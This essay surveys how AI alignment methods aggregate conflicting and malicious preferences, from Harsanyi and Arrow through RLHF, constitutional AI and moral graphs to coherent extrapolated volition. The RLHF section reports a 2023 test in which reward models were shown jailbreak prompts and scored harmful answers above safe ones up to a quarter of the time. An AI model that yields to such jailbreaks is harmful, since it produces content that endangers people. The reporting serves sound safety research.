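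It is also unclear why people with bad preferences would agree to a filter. In *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, Goodin suggests that they often accept it in return for having other people's bad preferences ignored too. He admits that this can't explain why a majority would protect a permanent minority whose restraint it will never need. In that case, he thinks, people must have taken certain moral principles to heart. The ten spectators have no selfish reason to adopt a filter if they are sure they will always be in the audience.

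### What Arrow ruled out

The best-known result in social choice theory, the study of collective decision procedures (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*), concerns the consistency of group rankings rather than bad motives. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that when there are at least three options, no rule that uses only people's rankings can always produce a consistent overall ranking and also meet three modest conditions. The rule must follow unanimous preferences, rank any two options by looking only at how people rank those two, and not let one person dictate every result. Majority voting can produce an inconsistent ranking even when no voter wishes anyone harm. Suppose one patient ranks a new roof above an ambulance and an ambulance above a boiler. A second prefers the ambulance, then the boiler, then the roof, and a third prefers the boiler, then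 the roof, then the ambulance. By two votes to one, the roof beats the ambulance, the ambulance beats the boiler and the boiler beats the roof. Ten sadists with identical rankings would produce a consistent result. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to Harsanyi's sum, which uses the strength of people's preferences as well as their order, but the cruelty still comes out ahead when preferences are added up this way.

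### Machines that learn what people want

An AI system that learns its aims from many people has to combine their preferences somehow, so writers on value alignment have inherited these problems. The computer scientist Stuart Russell discussed sadism and envy in *Human Compatible* (2019), where he proposed that machines should aim to satisfy human preferences and learn what they are mainly from human behaviour. He described a person, Alice, whose utility depends partly on how well Bob's life is going. In a simplified form,

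Alice's utility = *A* + *cB*,

where *A* is her own well-being, *B* is Bob's, and *c* measures how much she cares about him. If *c* is negative, she is a sadist. Russell cited Harsanyi and thought that designers might, with caution, refuse to let machines count preferences of that kind.

If Alice also envies Bob when he is better off than she is, we subtract *e*(*B* − *A*), and her utility becomes (1 + *e*)*A* + (*c* − *e*)*B*. Suppose she is fairly kind (*c* = 0.2) but more envious (*e* = 0.3). She then gains 0.1 whenever Bob loses 1, just as a mild sadist would. A machine that saw only her choices could not easily tell whether she was cruel, or fond of Bob but envious of him. Russell thought envy was harder to deal with than sadism, because so much of what people want depends on how they compare with others.

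In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel doubts that preferences should have this authority. Some are malicious, and some are for things that harm the person who wants them. Others are too modest, because people who have been deprived all their lives learn to expect little. Filtering out malicious preferences doesn't correct this last problem. If the victim has been treated badly for so long that he minds the cruelty only by 3, the ten spectators' pleasure outweighs his objection by 7, or by 2 if their pleasure counts for half. Removing their pleasure gives the right answer here, but the sum still greatly understates his suffering.

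Gabriel also notes that asking what people would want if they were rational and informed means correcting the preferences we observe, so the method is "no longer strictly empiricist". The correction wouldn't remove malice either, because on Hume's view a rational, well-informed person can still want to hurt someone. Before a machine learns values from data, somebody must decide whose behaviour to include, and whether to leave out sociopaths. Gabriel adds the familiar objections that people's preferences are often inconsistent, that maximising their satisfaction ignores how it is distributed, and that results such as Arrow's theorem limit any method of combining rankings.

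Gabriel would look instead for principles that people with different moral views could accept as fair. These principles might come from an overlapping consensus on human rights, from a choice behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, or from democratic discussion and voting. A right not to be tortured would protect the victim however large the audience, but a vote might not. Gabriel also warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, since earlier societies accepted serious injustices.

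Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, suggest that AI systems should follow society's preferences only where society has clear ones. If everyone prefers A to both B and C but people disagree about how B and C compare, a system could still follow the shared preference for A. To cover more cases, Korinek and Balwit would require something like near-universal agreement instead of universal agreement. A system could then refuse to discriminate against a minority even if a few people wanted it to. But in the spectators' world, ten of the eleven people (91 per cent) favour the cruelty, and with a hundred spectators the figure would be 99 per cent. The victim would need the protection of a human right, and Korinek and Balwit also mention human rights as a way to record what societies agree on.

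Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, go further and argue that designers should stop treating preferences as basic. They note that even supporters of the preference-based approach, such as Russell, count antisocial preferences among its difficulties, and that current methods still typically combine many people's preferences. They propose aligning each system with standards suited to its role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A good assistant, for example, wouldn't help stage the cruelty, however many people asked.

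This lets the victim refuse to agree, which neither Rousseau nor Harsanyi allowed him to do. But the spectators can also refuse to accept a standard that forbids their entertainment. The outcome then depends on bargaining, in which each side's strength depends on how it would fare without an agreement. If the cruelty goes ahead until everyone agrees to stop it, the victim will have to offer the spectators something to get their agreement.

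## What do present ways of training AI do with conflicting values?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), companies that train chatbots pay people to say which of two answers is better, and a formula turns these judgments into scores. The companies don't usually ask people to bargain with one another. RLHF combines their preferences even if nobody at the company has thought about how it should combine them.

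### From many judgments to one score

A company begins with a language model that has learned to write by predicting text. The model produces two answers to the same question, and a rater chooses the better one. After many raters have made many such choices, the company trains a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score. It looks for the scores that best fit the raters' choices, assuming that the chance of a rater choosing A over B is

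1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*)),

where *a* is A's score and *b* is B's. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. If A is one point ahead, it is 73 per cent.

Finally, the company adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of recent research, points out that when the penalty is weak, a small difference between two answers' scores can greatly change how often the model gives each one.

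Fitting one set of scores makes sense if the raters share a standard and sometimes misapply it. If 55 out of 100 raters think summary A is more accurate than summary B, the other 45 may have missed something. If they split the same way on whether it is wrong to eat meat, the 45 probably haven't misread anything, but the calculation is the same.

### Why the middle answer wins

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this procedure follows an old voting rule, the Borda count, although nobody chose it. The Borda count ranks options by how often, on average, they beat the others. A reward model ranks answers in the same order if it has unlimited comparisons, the pairs are chosen at random, and it can give each answer any score, regardless of the scores it gives the others.

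The two rankings match because a higher score always means a higher predicted average win rate, and when the scores fit as well as possible, each answer's predicted average equals its actual one. According to Halpern and colleagues, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already found this equality when working out how to rank tournament players.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to eat meat. Answer A says no, B sets out both sides, and C says yes. Of the raters, 55 per cent rank A first, B second and C third, and the other 45 per cent rank B first, C second and A third. The table shows how often each answer wins, and the best-fitting scores when C's score is set to zero.

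| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0.99 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% | 1.52 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% | 0 |

B gets the highest score although most raters prefer A to B. The scores don't fit the data well, since they imply that A would beat B only 37 per cent of the time. B leads because it beats C every time. If the company had never included C, A would have won by 55 to 45. On these figures, B wins only if C makes up more than a tenth of the answers compared, and that share doesn't depend on anything about B.

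B still has some merit, since every rater puts it first or second, while 45 per cent put A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count tends to favour answers that no group strongly objects to, though critics complain that this rewards blandness. But the rankings don't show how strongly anyone feels. B is probably the better answer if the majority barely prefers A to B and the minority can't stand A, but A is probably better if the majority can't stand B and the minority barely minds A. B wins in both cases because the rankings are the same.

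Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which losing this information does harm. A company trains a chatbot to advise school students on getting into college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. Suppose that 80 per cent of students lose 1 point of benefit by reading about it and 20 per cent gain 20 points. On average, students gain 3.2 points, but 80 per cent of raters prefer the answer without the grant, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. No method that uses only comparisons can always avoid this, because people with quite different interests can produce the same comparisons.

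The victim of the ten spectators does worse here than under Harsanyi's sum of utilities, where he could win if he suffered enough. If all eleven people compare the cruelty with its absence, the cruelty wins by ten to one however much it hurts him. But Siththaranjan and colleagues observe that serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Counting votes prevents a single fanatic from outweighing everyone else.

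### Small choices that change the winner

Later research found that the result also depends on decisions that look purely technical. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers and discard the size of the majority before they train the reward model. This replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. A beats both B and C, so it wins. An engineer who takes majority votes, thinking this only removes noise from the data, therefore makes the chatbot take a side on eating meat.

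Paraphrases cause a similar problem, because a language model often produces the same answer in many slightly different forms. If the comparisons include nine versions of A and one each of B and C, C comes up too rarely to help B, and A wins even though the raters' preferences haven't changed. Procaccia and colleagues have proposed giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but then someone has to decide how similar answers must be before they get less weight.

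Real reward models also fail the third condition of the Borda result, because they score answers by the features they share instead of scoring each answer separately. If raters usually prefer longer answers, the model learns to reward length, and it may then score a long answer above a short one that every rater prefers. Ge and colleagues proved that such failures can happen in simple reward models, and Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to more complex ones. These proofs don't establish how often the failures happen. But respect for unanimous preferences was one of the few requirements that Harsanyi and Arrow both assumed, and a method can violate it just by generalising from one answer to another.

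One alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, doesn't use scores. It looks for a way of answering that does at least as well as any other in head-to-head comparisons, which may involve choosing among answers at random. When votes form a cycle, as the three patients' votes did over the roof, the ambulance and the boiler, it would recommend each option a third of the time. In the meat example it would always give answer A, since A beats both of the others.

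Gölz and colleagues calculated the worst case for these methods, measured by how many times better the best answer is for people than the one the method gives. They assumed that raters choose more reliably when the difference matters more to them, and used *η* for how reliable raters are overall. When *η* is large, the ratio can reach at least about *η* for standard reward learning, whereas Nash learning keeps it to about *η*/2. No method can guarantee a lower ratio from one anonymous comparison per rater. More reliable raters make the worst case worse because a perfectly reliable rater always picks the answer they prefer, whether they prefer it slightly or need it desperately.

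It may help to ask each rater for more than one comparison. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. Adding up the raters' gains gives a tie, but Nash's bargaining rule, which multiplies them, favours the first answer. With one comparison each, the raters would split evenly, as they would if they were all indifferent between the two. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each rater can be enough, under fairly mild assumptions, to work out what kinds of raters there are. A company could then choose whether to add their gains, multiply them or put the worst-off group first.

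### What happens to malice?

RLHF has no step for asking raters why they chose an answer. A rater who likes an insulting answer because it will hurt someone counts as much as one who dislikes it for the same reason. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters may also have a reason to lie. In the meat example, the 55 per cent could falsely rank B last. B's average would fall to 45 per cent and C's would rise to 50, so A would win with 55. But if the other raters expected this, they could falsely rank C first. C would then win with an average of 72.5 per cent, although everyone prefers B to C.

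Paid raters who each see a few pairs probably don't care enough to attempt this, and the company usually tells them to pick the more helpful, truthful or harmless answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that raters making such choices are judging answers against a standard, not showing what they themselves want. So protection against malice depends mainly on whoever chooses the raters and writes their instructions.

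That protection can weaken once the company combines the data. In 2022 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published a set of comparisons in which raters chose the more helpful answer in one half and the more harmless answer in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how often it agreed with raters about which answer to an ordinary question was more helpful.

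| Trained on | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreed about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful choices | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless choices | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

A reward model trained only on the harmless choices almost never scored the harmful answer higher, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. Adding the helpful choices to the training data made it score the harmful answer higher a quarter of the time. In effect, a sufficiently helpful answer could now outweigh the ban on harm.

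The last row uses a method that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that people judged the answer by different standards. Estimating the range didn't help by itself, since the failure rate was 32.1 per cent when the researchers used the average. The improvement came from using a score near the bottom of the range, which gives the harshest judgment something like a veto. The test was done in 2023 on reward models, not finished chatbots, so it doesn't show how often current systems fail.

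### Looking for common ground

Another approach lets people respond to a proposal before it is final. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues tested a system called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. One language model drafts several statements that the group might accept, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The members then rank the best drafts and criticise the winner, and the system uses their criticisms to revise it.

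With a fixed set of answers, raters can only choose between A, B and C. The machine can write a fourth, perhaps one that defends eating meat but condemns factory farming. This is closer to what a human mediator does, and the new answer may suit both sides better than any they started with.

The study's 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Groups that used the machine became less divided, while groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not. The researchers found the same pattern in a citizens' assembly that reflected the UK population. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, participants thought the machine's statements were clearer than the mediators' and presented the majority's position better, but there was no significant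 difference in how well the two included the minority's position. The paper *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) credits the machine with including dissenting voices. Both may be right if the human mediators included those voices just as well.

It is less clear what the participants had agreed to. In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), Tessler and colleagues define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't deeply believe it. By that definition, their agreement would be a compromise in some cases and a shared conviction in others. Habermas's theory may not support the machine either. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's objection that Habermas never wanted discussion to aim at consensus. The participants also never talk to one another, as *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) observes,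 so they can't ask an opponent what she meant.

The machine searches for whatever the group will endorse, so people who all dislike an absent neighbour may quickly find common ground against him. He is protected only if the organiser invites him or refuses to ask the question. Taking part is also slow. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a way for people to save time by sending AI representatives to deliberate for them, but a faithful representative of a spiteful person would presumably be spiteful too.

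### Asking the public for principles

Companies can also write down what they want from a model. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares answers using a written list of principles, and its comparisons replace many of those made by people. Anyone can read the list and object to it, which is hard to do with large numbers of anonymous ratings.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest principles and vote on them through the online platform Polis. Polis groups people by how they vote, and the organisers kept statements that had support in all the groups. This makes it harder for a large faction to impose its own principles. The organisers left out statements that divided the groups, such as those about whether an AI should put the common good above individual liberty, so the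 public's list contained no compromise on these questions. Anthropic trained one model on this list and another on its own list. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's list showed less social bias.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, complain that what people agreed on was often too vague to guide a model. Statements with broad support included "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun". These examples support their criticism, although they were promoting a rival method. People who disagree about abortion can all vote for doing the right thing. Halpern and colleagues add that a constitution is itself made by combining people's views, and that someone still has to decide what to do when its principles conflict.

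In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people from several countries to judge chatbot answers, and compared their judgments with its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. The company changed some passages as a result, but it decided which suggestions to adopt. Under the Model Spec, a model should present the main views on a disputed question fairly and not push an agenda. By that standard, B would be the better answer in the meat example, whether or not C was in the comparison.

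Anthropic went further in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. Where ethical traditions disagree, it wants Claude to lean towards those that value cooperation, compromise and terms that many different people could accept. But it rules out compromise on a few things that Claude must never do, such as helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. This resembles Margalit's view that most compromises are worth making but a few are rotten.

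Voting across groups gives some protection against malice, since a statement that only one hostile group likes will fail, but it doesn't protect against a prejudice that all the groups share. The organisers of the 2023 exercise also removed statements that they themselves judged hateful. In both companies' exercises, the company set the limits, though the public could suggest them.

### The moral graph

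Klingefjord and colleagues reject averaging altogether. They argue that people's values often differ because their lives do, and that averaging discards information about which value suits which situation. People's values also change as they learn. A new parent may value obedience at first and later decide that helping a child to understand matters more. They write that averaging the views of new and experienced parents would mean choosing "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge".

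Their method starts with an interview. A chatbot asks a participant how an AI should answer a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. If the participant replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks what he pays attention to in such choices and why it matters to him. It then writes a card describing the value. One card was about encouraging the girl to make her own choice without imposing an agenda, and another was about helping her find people in her life with more experience. People who would vote differently on abortion law might well accept both as advice to her.

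Next, participants read short stories in which someone moves from one value to another, and say whether the person has become wiser. If most say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second. The arrows make up a "moral graph". To find the wisest values, the researchers use PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. A value ranks highly if arrows point to it from values that have many arrows pointing to them.

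The researchers tried this with 500 people representative of the American population, using three questions about abortion, a disobedient child and the weapons that rioters carried at the US Capitol in January 2021. The median participant took fifteen minutes. The result was 85 values joined by 100 arrows, with only one small circle. Afterwards, 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought their own value was placed fairly even if others had judged it less wise. The method scored better on such questions than the researchers' two exercises on Polis. On abortion, the value that women with relevant experience mentioned most often rose towards the top as more people took part, whereas it slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. Nobody had told the system to treat these women as experts.

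These results show that people liked the process, but they are weaker evidence that it identifies wiser values. GPT-4, the language model behind the interviews, also wrote the stories, and the researchers had instructed it to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. It would help to show half the participants a story with the same two values in reverse order, and see whether they still agreed about which was wiser. The researchers hadn't yet trained a model on the graph.

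The method also involves some aggregation, since it takes a majority to draw an arrow. But people vote on which value is wiser, not on which they like, and a good answer can be one that nobody held at first. Someone who values honesty and someone who values tact may both come to prefer a third value that explains when each matters more. By Räikkä's definition, this would be agreement but not compromise. The method offers little when no such value exists. The researchers left out the roughly 4 per cent of conflicts they couldn't resolve, and say that real struggles for power may need a vote or separate models for each side.

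They also say that the interviews are meant to handle well-meaning people who repeat slogans, and that malicious participants would require other measures. A sadist might find it hard to describe a value that others would call wise, but a thousand people with the same prejudice could vote for each other's values. Whoever runs the process would then have to set the limits. In this trial, that was a research institute with funding from OpenAI, and one of the three authors worked at OpenAI for most of the project.

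### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace aggregation with agreed norms for each system's role. A self-driving car should stop at red lights no matter how many passengers are in a hurry, and an assistant should try to talk an angry man out of hurting anyone.

Their practical argument is that no company or government with a realistic chance of building an AI that served all of humanity equally would have an incentive to do so, and that one that did would hold enormous power. Self-interested developers might still accept common limits, because each would benefit if the others kept to them. Norms also require less agreement, since people who could never agree on how to rank every possible future might all agree that a chatbot should not help poison a reservoir.

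Norms can also give some people more say than others. If most raters don't notice a certain kind of insult, counting all raters equally will produce a chatbot that uses it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing more raters from the people an answer is likely to harm. They would also consider giving copyright holders a veto over copying, even if most users would enjoy the copies. The spectators' victim needs the same kind of veto.

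The most serious difficulty for the proposal is that people may fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that designers could use the norms people *would* agree to. Where a system hardly affects outsiders, each group could have its own. Where it does affect them, the researchers hope that people will at least negotiate minimum safety standards to avoid disaster.

Giving each group its own system seems a good answer to disputes about whether a chatbot should swear, but it doesn't help when one group wants its system to harm another. Appealing to what people would agree to raises the problem Gauthier faced with the burning barn, since the answer depends on where the imaginary bargaining starts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that a fair agreement may need a fair starting point, or a requirement that nobody could reasonably reject the terms, but they don't choose between the two.

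They could fairly reply that aggregation also needs an outside standard, if only to filter out malice. People may also find it easier to agree on a ban on torture than on a scale for comparing everyone's pleasures and pains. This is a good reason to prefer norms, and it doesn't require the spectators' consent. But it means that the ban protects the victim because torture is wrong, or because nobody could reasonably ask him to put up with it. The spectators' consent would make the ban easier to enforce.

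Somebody must also have the authority to impose such a ban on those who reject it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope for democratic bodies that could exercise that authority over AI systems. For now, a company that asks the public to help write its norms can still reject the public's advice.

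## How good a future could bargaining among conflicting values produce?

A company that consults the public learns what people want now, including wishes that rest on mistakes and grudges. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that a superintelligence should act on what people would want under better conditions. Such a system would be so much cleverer than people that its aims would shape the whole future.

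### What would people want if they knew more?

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for A and his volition is for B. Yudkowsky describes extrapolating people's volition as predicting what they would choose if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together".

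The third change affects bad motives. In another example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his plan, so the machine wouldn't count Steve's death among the things Fred wants. Harsanyi's informed preferences leave out factual mistakes, careless reasoning and rash choices, but a calm, well-informed man can still hate someone. Yudkowsky's method can discount even a lasting hatred if Fred wants to be rid of it. It may not discount the hatred of a man who is proud of it and would still be proud of it after years of thought.

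The machine would then compare everyone's extrapolated wishes and act only where they agree, or "cohere". In an example from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, nearly everybody would want to avoid being killed by a badly designed machine, but they would still like different pizza toppings, so the superintelligence should prevent the disaster and let people choose their own pizza. Yudkowsky thought that a strong, settled wish of 10 per cent of humanity might block a weak and confused wish of 60 per cent. He also wanted the machine to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose the machine predicts that we would treasure cheesecake if we had developed much further, for reasons we can't understand now. It shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop us from destroying the cheesecake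 we have.

Arbital also explains why splitting the difference would be a mistake. Suppose one scientist thinks an electron's mass is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and another thinks it is 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴. Neither wants to program a machine with a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹, which is wrong by a factor of a thousand whichever scientist is right. But they can agree to let the machine work out the answer from the evidence. People who disagree about morality could likewise agree to ask what they would all think if they knew more, each expecting the answer to match their own view.

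Yudkowsky hoped this would give people less reason to fight over the machine. He imagined members of al-Qaeda building it and honestly fearing they might make a mistake. He would tell them not to trust their present beliefs and to consult all of humanity, and he thought they would give him the same advice.

Thomas Cederborg, a critic of the proposal, argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) that humanity has no will that exists independently of anyone's decisions, as an electron's mass does. Somebody must first choose a rule for combining billions of people's wishes, and different rules produce different results, so a machine can't find the correct rule through intelligence alone. The choice matters a great deal when people would still disagree after learning everything there is to know, but less where nearly everyone would agree, since most sensible rules would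 then give the same result.

People can also disagree about whose wishes to include. Arbital proposes including all living humans, as the most obvious group for everyone to settle on. A commenter replied that people could argue just as well for including animals, the dead or future generations. The commenter added that if the aim is to prevent a fight, each person needs enough influence to have no reason to start one. Equal weights would give the researchers, investors and regulators who could stop the project much less influence than they have now.

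### What if most people are rotten?

Yudkowsky expected readers to object that other people are "rotten bastards" whose extrapolated wishes would be no better than their present ones. He replied that anyone who thinks so must be comparing them with something nicer, and that this idea came from a human mind. If a person imagines a horrible future and says "Yuck", the machine is meant to extrapolate the part of the person that reacts that way.

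This proves only that somebody has the better standard. Yudkowsky himself went on to ask what would happen if only 20 per cent of people cared about being nice. The other 80 per cent wouldn't vote themselves into hell, but he saw "a real possibility" that they would let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. He thought most people probably do want to be better, but admitted he was relying on intuition.

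He still refused to write a bill of rights into the machine. If he listed ten rights, he said, he would get at least three wrong, and imposing them would amount to taking over the world. He was willing to have a "Last Judge", who would review the predicted outcome and could only approve it or stop the machine. If the judge stopped it, the programmers might try again with a different method, but no more than about three times, because otherwise they would in effect be choosing the result themselves.

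Arbital describes a more elaborate check. The machine first works out what everyone would want, and then what the project's contributors would want. It uses the contributors' extrapolated wishes only to accept or reject the first result. If that result is rejected, the machine starts again but leaves out any part of a person that would ignore everybody else if it had the power to. This is a kind of preference laundering, and the people it excludes have little ground for complaint, since they would have done the same to others. If the second result is rejected too, the machine shuts down. The tortured beings still have no vote, so they are safe only if the contributors, or the people left after the exclusions, care about them.

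### A parliament of delegates

In a later version of the proposal, each person has a delegate who represents their extrapolated wishes, and the delegates negotiate over what the machine will do. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested in 2009 that someone torn between several moral theories could imagine delegates for each one bargaining in a parliament. Delegates can give way on matters they care little about to get more influence on others. A vegan's delegate might use nearly all her influence to protect animals. According to Arbital, her side would probably win even if it is small, because hardly anyone in a rich future would gain much from hurting animals.

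The delegates must negotiate as if the final vote will be decided by a lottery in which an option with 1 per cent of the votes has a 1 per cent chance of winning. No lottery actually takes place. The rule exists because in an ordinary vote 51 per cent of the delegates could do whatever they liked to the other 49 per cent.

Cederborg (2023) found in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that this rule rewards people who want to hurt others. Suppose one person in a hundred is a religious fanatic who wants the other ninety-nine to suffer as heretics. He isn't bluffing to get a better deal, and nobody else wishes anyone harm. The table gives invented values for three outcomes.

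| | Each of the ninety-nine | The fanatic |
|---|---|---|
| A good life for everyone | 1 | 0 |
| A lesser punishment for heretics | −5 | 50 |
| The worst punishment | −1,000 | 100 |

If the delegates can't agree, they expect a 99 per cent chance of the good life and a 1 per cent chance of the worst punishment. To each of the ninety-nine, this is worth

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01.

The lesser punishment is worth −5, so all ninety-nine would rather accept it for certain than enter the lottery. They outnumber the fanatic ninety-nine to one, but each would vote for her own punishment if he would accept nothing less.

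Whether the fanatic can hold out for that much depends on how the delegates bargain. Suppose they can agree on a mixture of outcomes, such as the good life with a small chance of the lesser punishment, and they use Nash's rule, which maximizes the product of everyone's gains over the lottery. The fanatic then does worse than he might have hoped, unless the worst punishment is extremely bad.

| Worst punishment, for each of the ninety-nine | Value of the lottery to them | Agreed chance of the lesser punishment |
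|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | −9.01 | 3.6% |
| −10,000 | −99.01 | 19% |
| −50,000 | −499.01 | 85% |

The fanatic's preferences are the same in every row, yet he gets more of what he wants as the worst punishment becomes worse. Cederborg argues that a superintelligence could always think of a worse punishment, so there is hardly any limit to what the others might accept to avoid it. This is threat advantage again, except that the lottery creates the threat without the fanatic having to make one.

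In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to the Arbital page accepting the objection. He wrote that if hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good, 1 per cent of the population could "steal the entire future". He thought this was more than enough reason not to bargain from such a lottery. He also thought that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't clever enough to build the machine.

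Readers of Cederborg's post suggested that the problem might never arise. One commenter thought that real fanatics are rare and that people who call for eternal torture are confused and would change their minds on reflection. They also thought that future minds might be able to feel as much pleasure as pain, which would make hell a weaker threat. Cederborg replied that the rule gives the most influence to whoever is most determined to hurt others, regardless of their reasons or numbers. Rarity does help if there is a limit to how bad the punishment can be. One fanatic in a million with a punishment worth −1,000 lowers the value of the lottery by only about 0.001, but a punishment worth −1 billion would lower it by 1,000.

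### Taking the threat out

An obvious fix is to change what happens if the delegates fail to agree. Suppose the machine would then do nothing, which is worth 0 to everyone. With the first set of values, Nash's rule now gives the fanatic only a one in 600 chance of the lesser punishment. Without a filter, the rule still has to give his malice some weight, because if he had no chance, his gain would be zero and so would the product of the gains.

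This fix also helps anyone who is content with things as they are. A healthy landowner can demand better terms than a patient who will die without the machine's help, because the landowner can wait for an agreement. It is also unclear whether powerful people would accept such a starting point. Another commenter pointed out that states with large armies will compare any deal with what they could get by force.

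Cederborg would instead give each person a say over preferences about her. If a preference is about Steve, the machine ignores it unless it shows concern for his well-being or Steve agrees that the machine should count it. The fanatic therefore can't use Steve's punishment as a bargaining tool. This rule is milder than Dworkin's proposal to ignore all preferences about other people, since a mother's wish for her son to be happy still counts. Cederborg thinks almost anyone who would have to live with the machine needs some protection of this kind, though it wouldn't make the machine safe on its own.

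The protection depends on how the designers interpret it. A fanatic who believes that pain will save Steve's soul could say he is concerned for Steve's well-being. Cederborg relies on a common-sense reading that would reject this, but someone has to define common sense for the machine. A factory owner's wish to burn coal isn't about Steve, even if Steve lives next door. And a fanatic could ask the machine to create new people and punish them instead. If Steve would care about them, their suffering might be the best way to hurt him. So the rule also has to protect people who don't yet exist.

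A complete veto would be stronger, but it would create other problems. A reader of the same post proposed that the machine allow no outcome that includes anyone against his will. If every change also needed Steve's consent, he could demand a fortune for agreeing to a new hospital. Yudkowsky had another objection to letting each person's extrapolated wishes govern their own life. A six-month-old baby may have no wish to become an ordinary adult, so a machine that followed only the baby's own wishes might turn it into something its parents wouldn't recognise. Cederborg's rule could avoid this by also counting the parents' concern for the baby.

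A Last Judge might catch a bad result before the machine acts on it. But Cederborg points out that programmers would also have to define how to extrapolate the judge's wishes, and could get this wrong. He sees the judge as a precaution that programmers could add to any plan, not a reason to choose a bad one.

### Trading with people who disagree

People with different values can help one another through what the philosopher Toby Ord named moral trade in 2015, an exchange that makes the world better by each party's own moral standards. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, gives the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops dropping litter.

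Suppose Bob's recycling is worth 5 by Annie's standard and nothing by his own, while a clean street is worth 5 by Bob's standard and nothing by hers. Each change also causes trouble that both standards count as a loss of 1. The exchange then improves the world by 5 − 2 = 3 according to both of them, even though Annie still thinks litter is harmless and Bob still thinks recycling is a waste of time.

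Ord noted that each of them needs two kinds of trust. Annie, for example, must believe that Bob will keep his promise and that he wouldn't have started recycling anyway. Forethought thinks superintelligent machines could provide contracts that nobody can break, which would help with the first kind of trust. The second is harder because it depends on what Bob would have done without a contract. If Annie starts dropping litter just so that Bob will offer her something to stop, the trade has become extortion.

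### Will people agree in the end?

Forethought asks how much moral trade could do for the distant future. Its essay starts from the claim that only a narrow range of likely futures, which it calls "mostly great", would achieve most of the value that people could achieve. People can still hit a narrow target if they aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet people build thousands of them on purpose. So Forethought first considers whether most people with power will come to understand what is good and want to promote it.

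Forethought observes that health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any purpose, so people's current agreement about their value may not last once everyone has plenty of them. For example, someone who values pleasure and someone who values getting what one wants can both support a new hospital. But given enough technology, the first might want to turn people into constantly blissful beings with hardly any desires left, and the second might think this a disaster. Forethought compares people today to walkers who have gone ten metres from the same spot. They must still be close together, but after a hundred miles even small differences in direction would leave them far apart.

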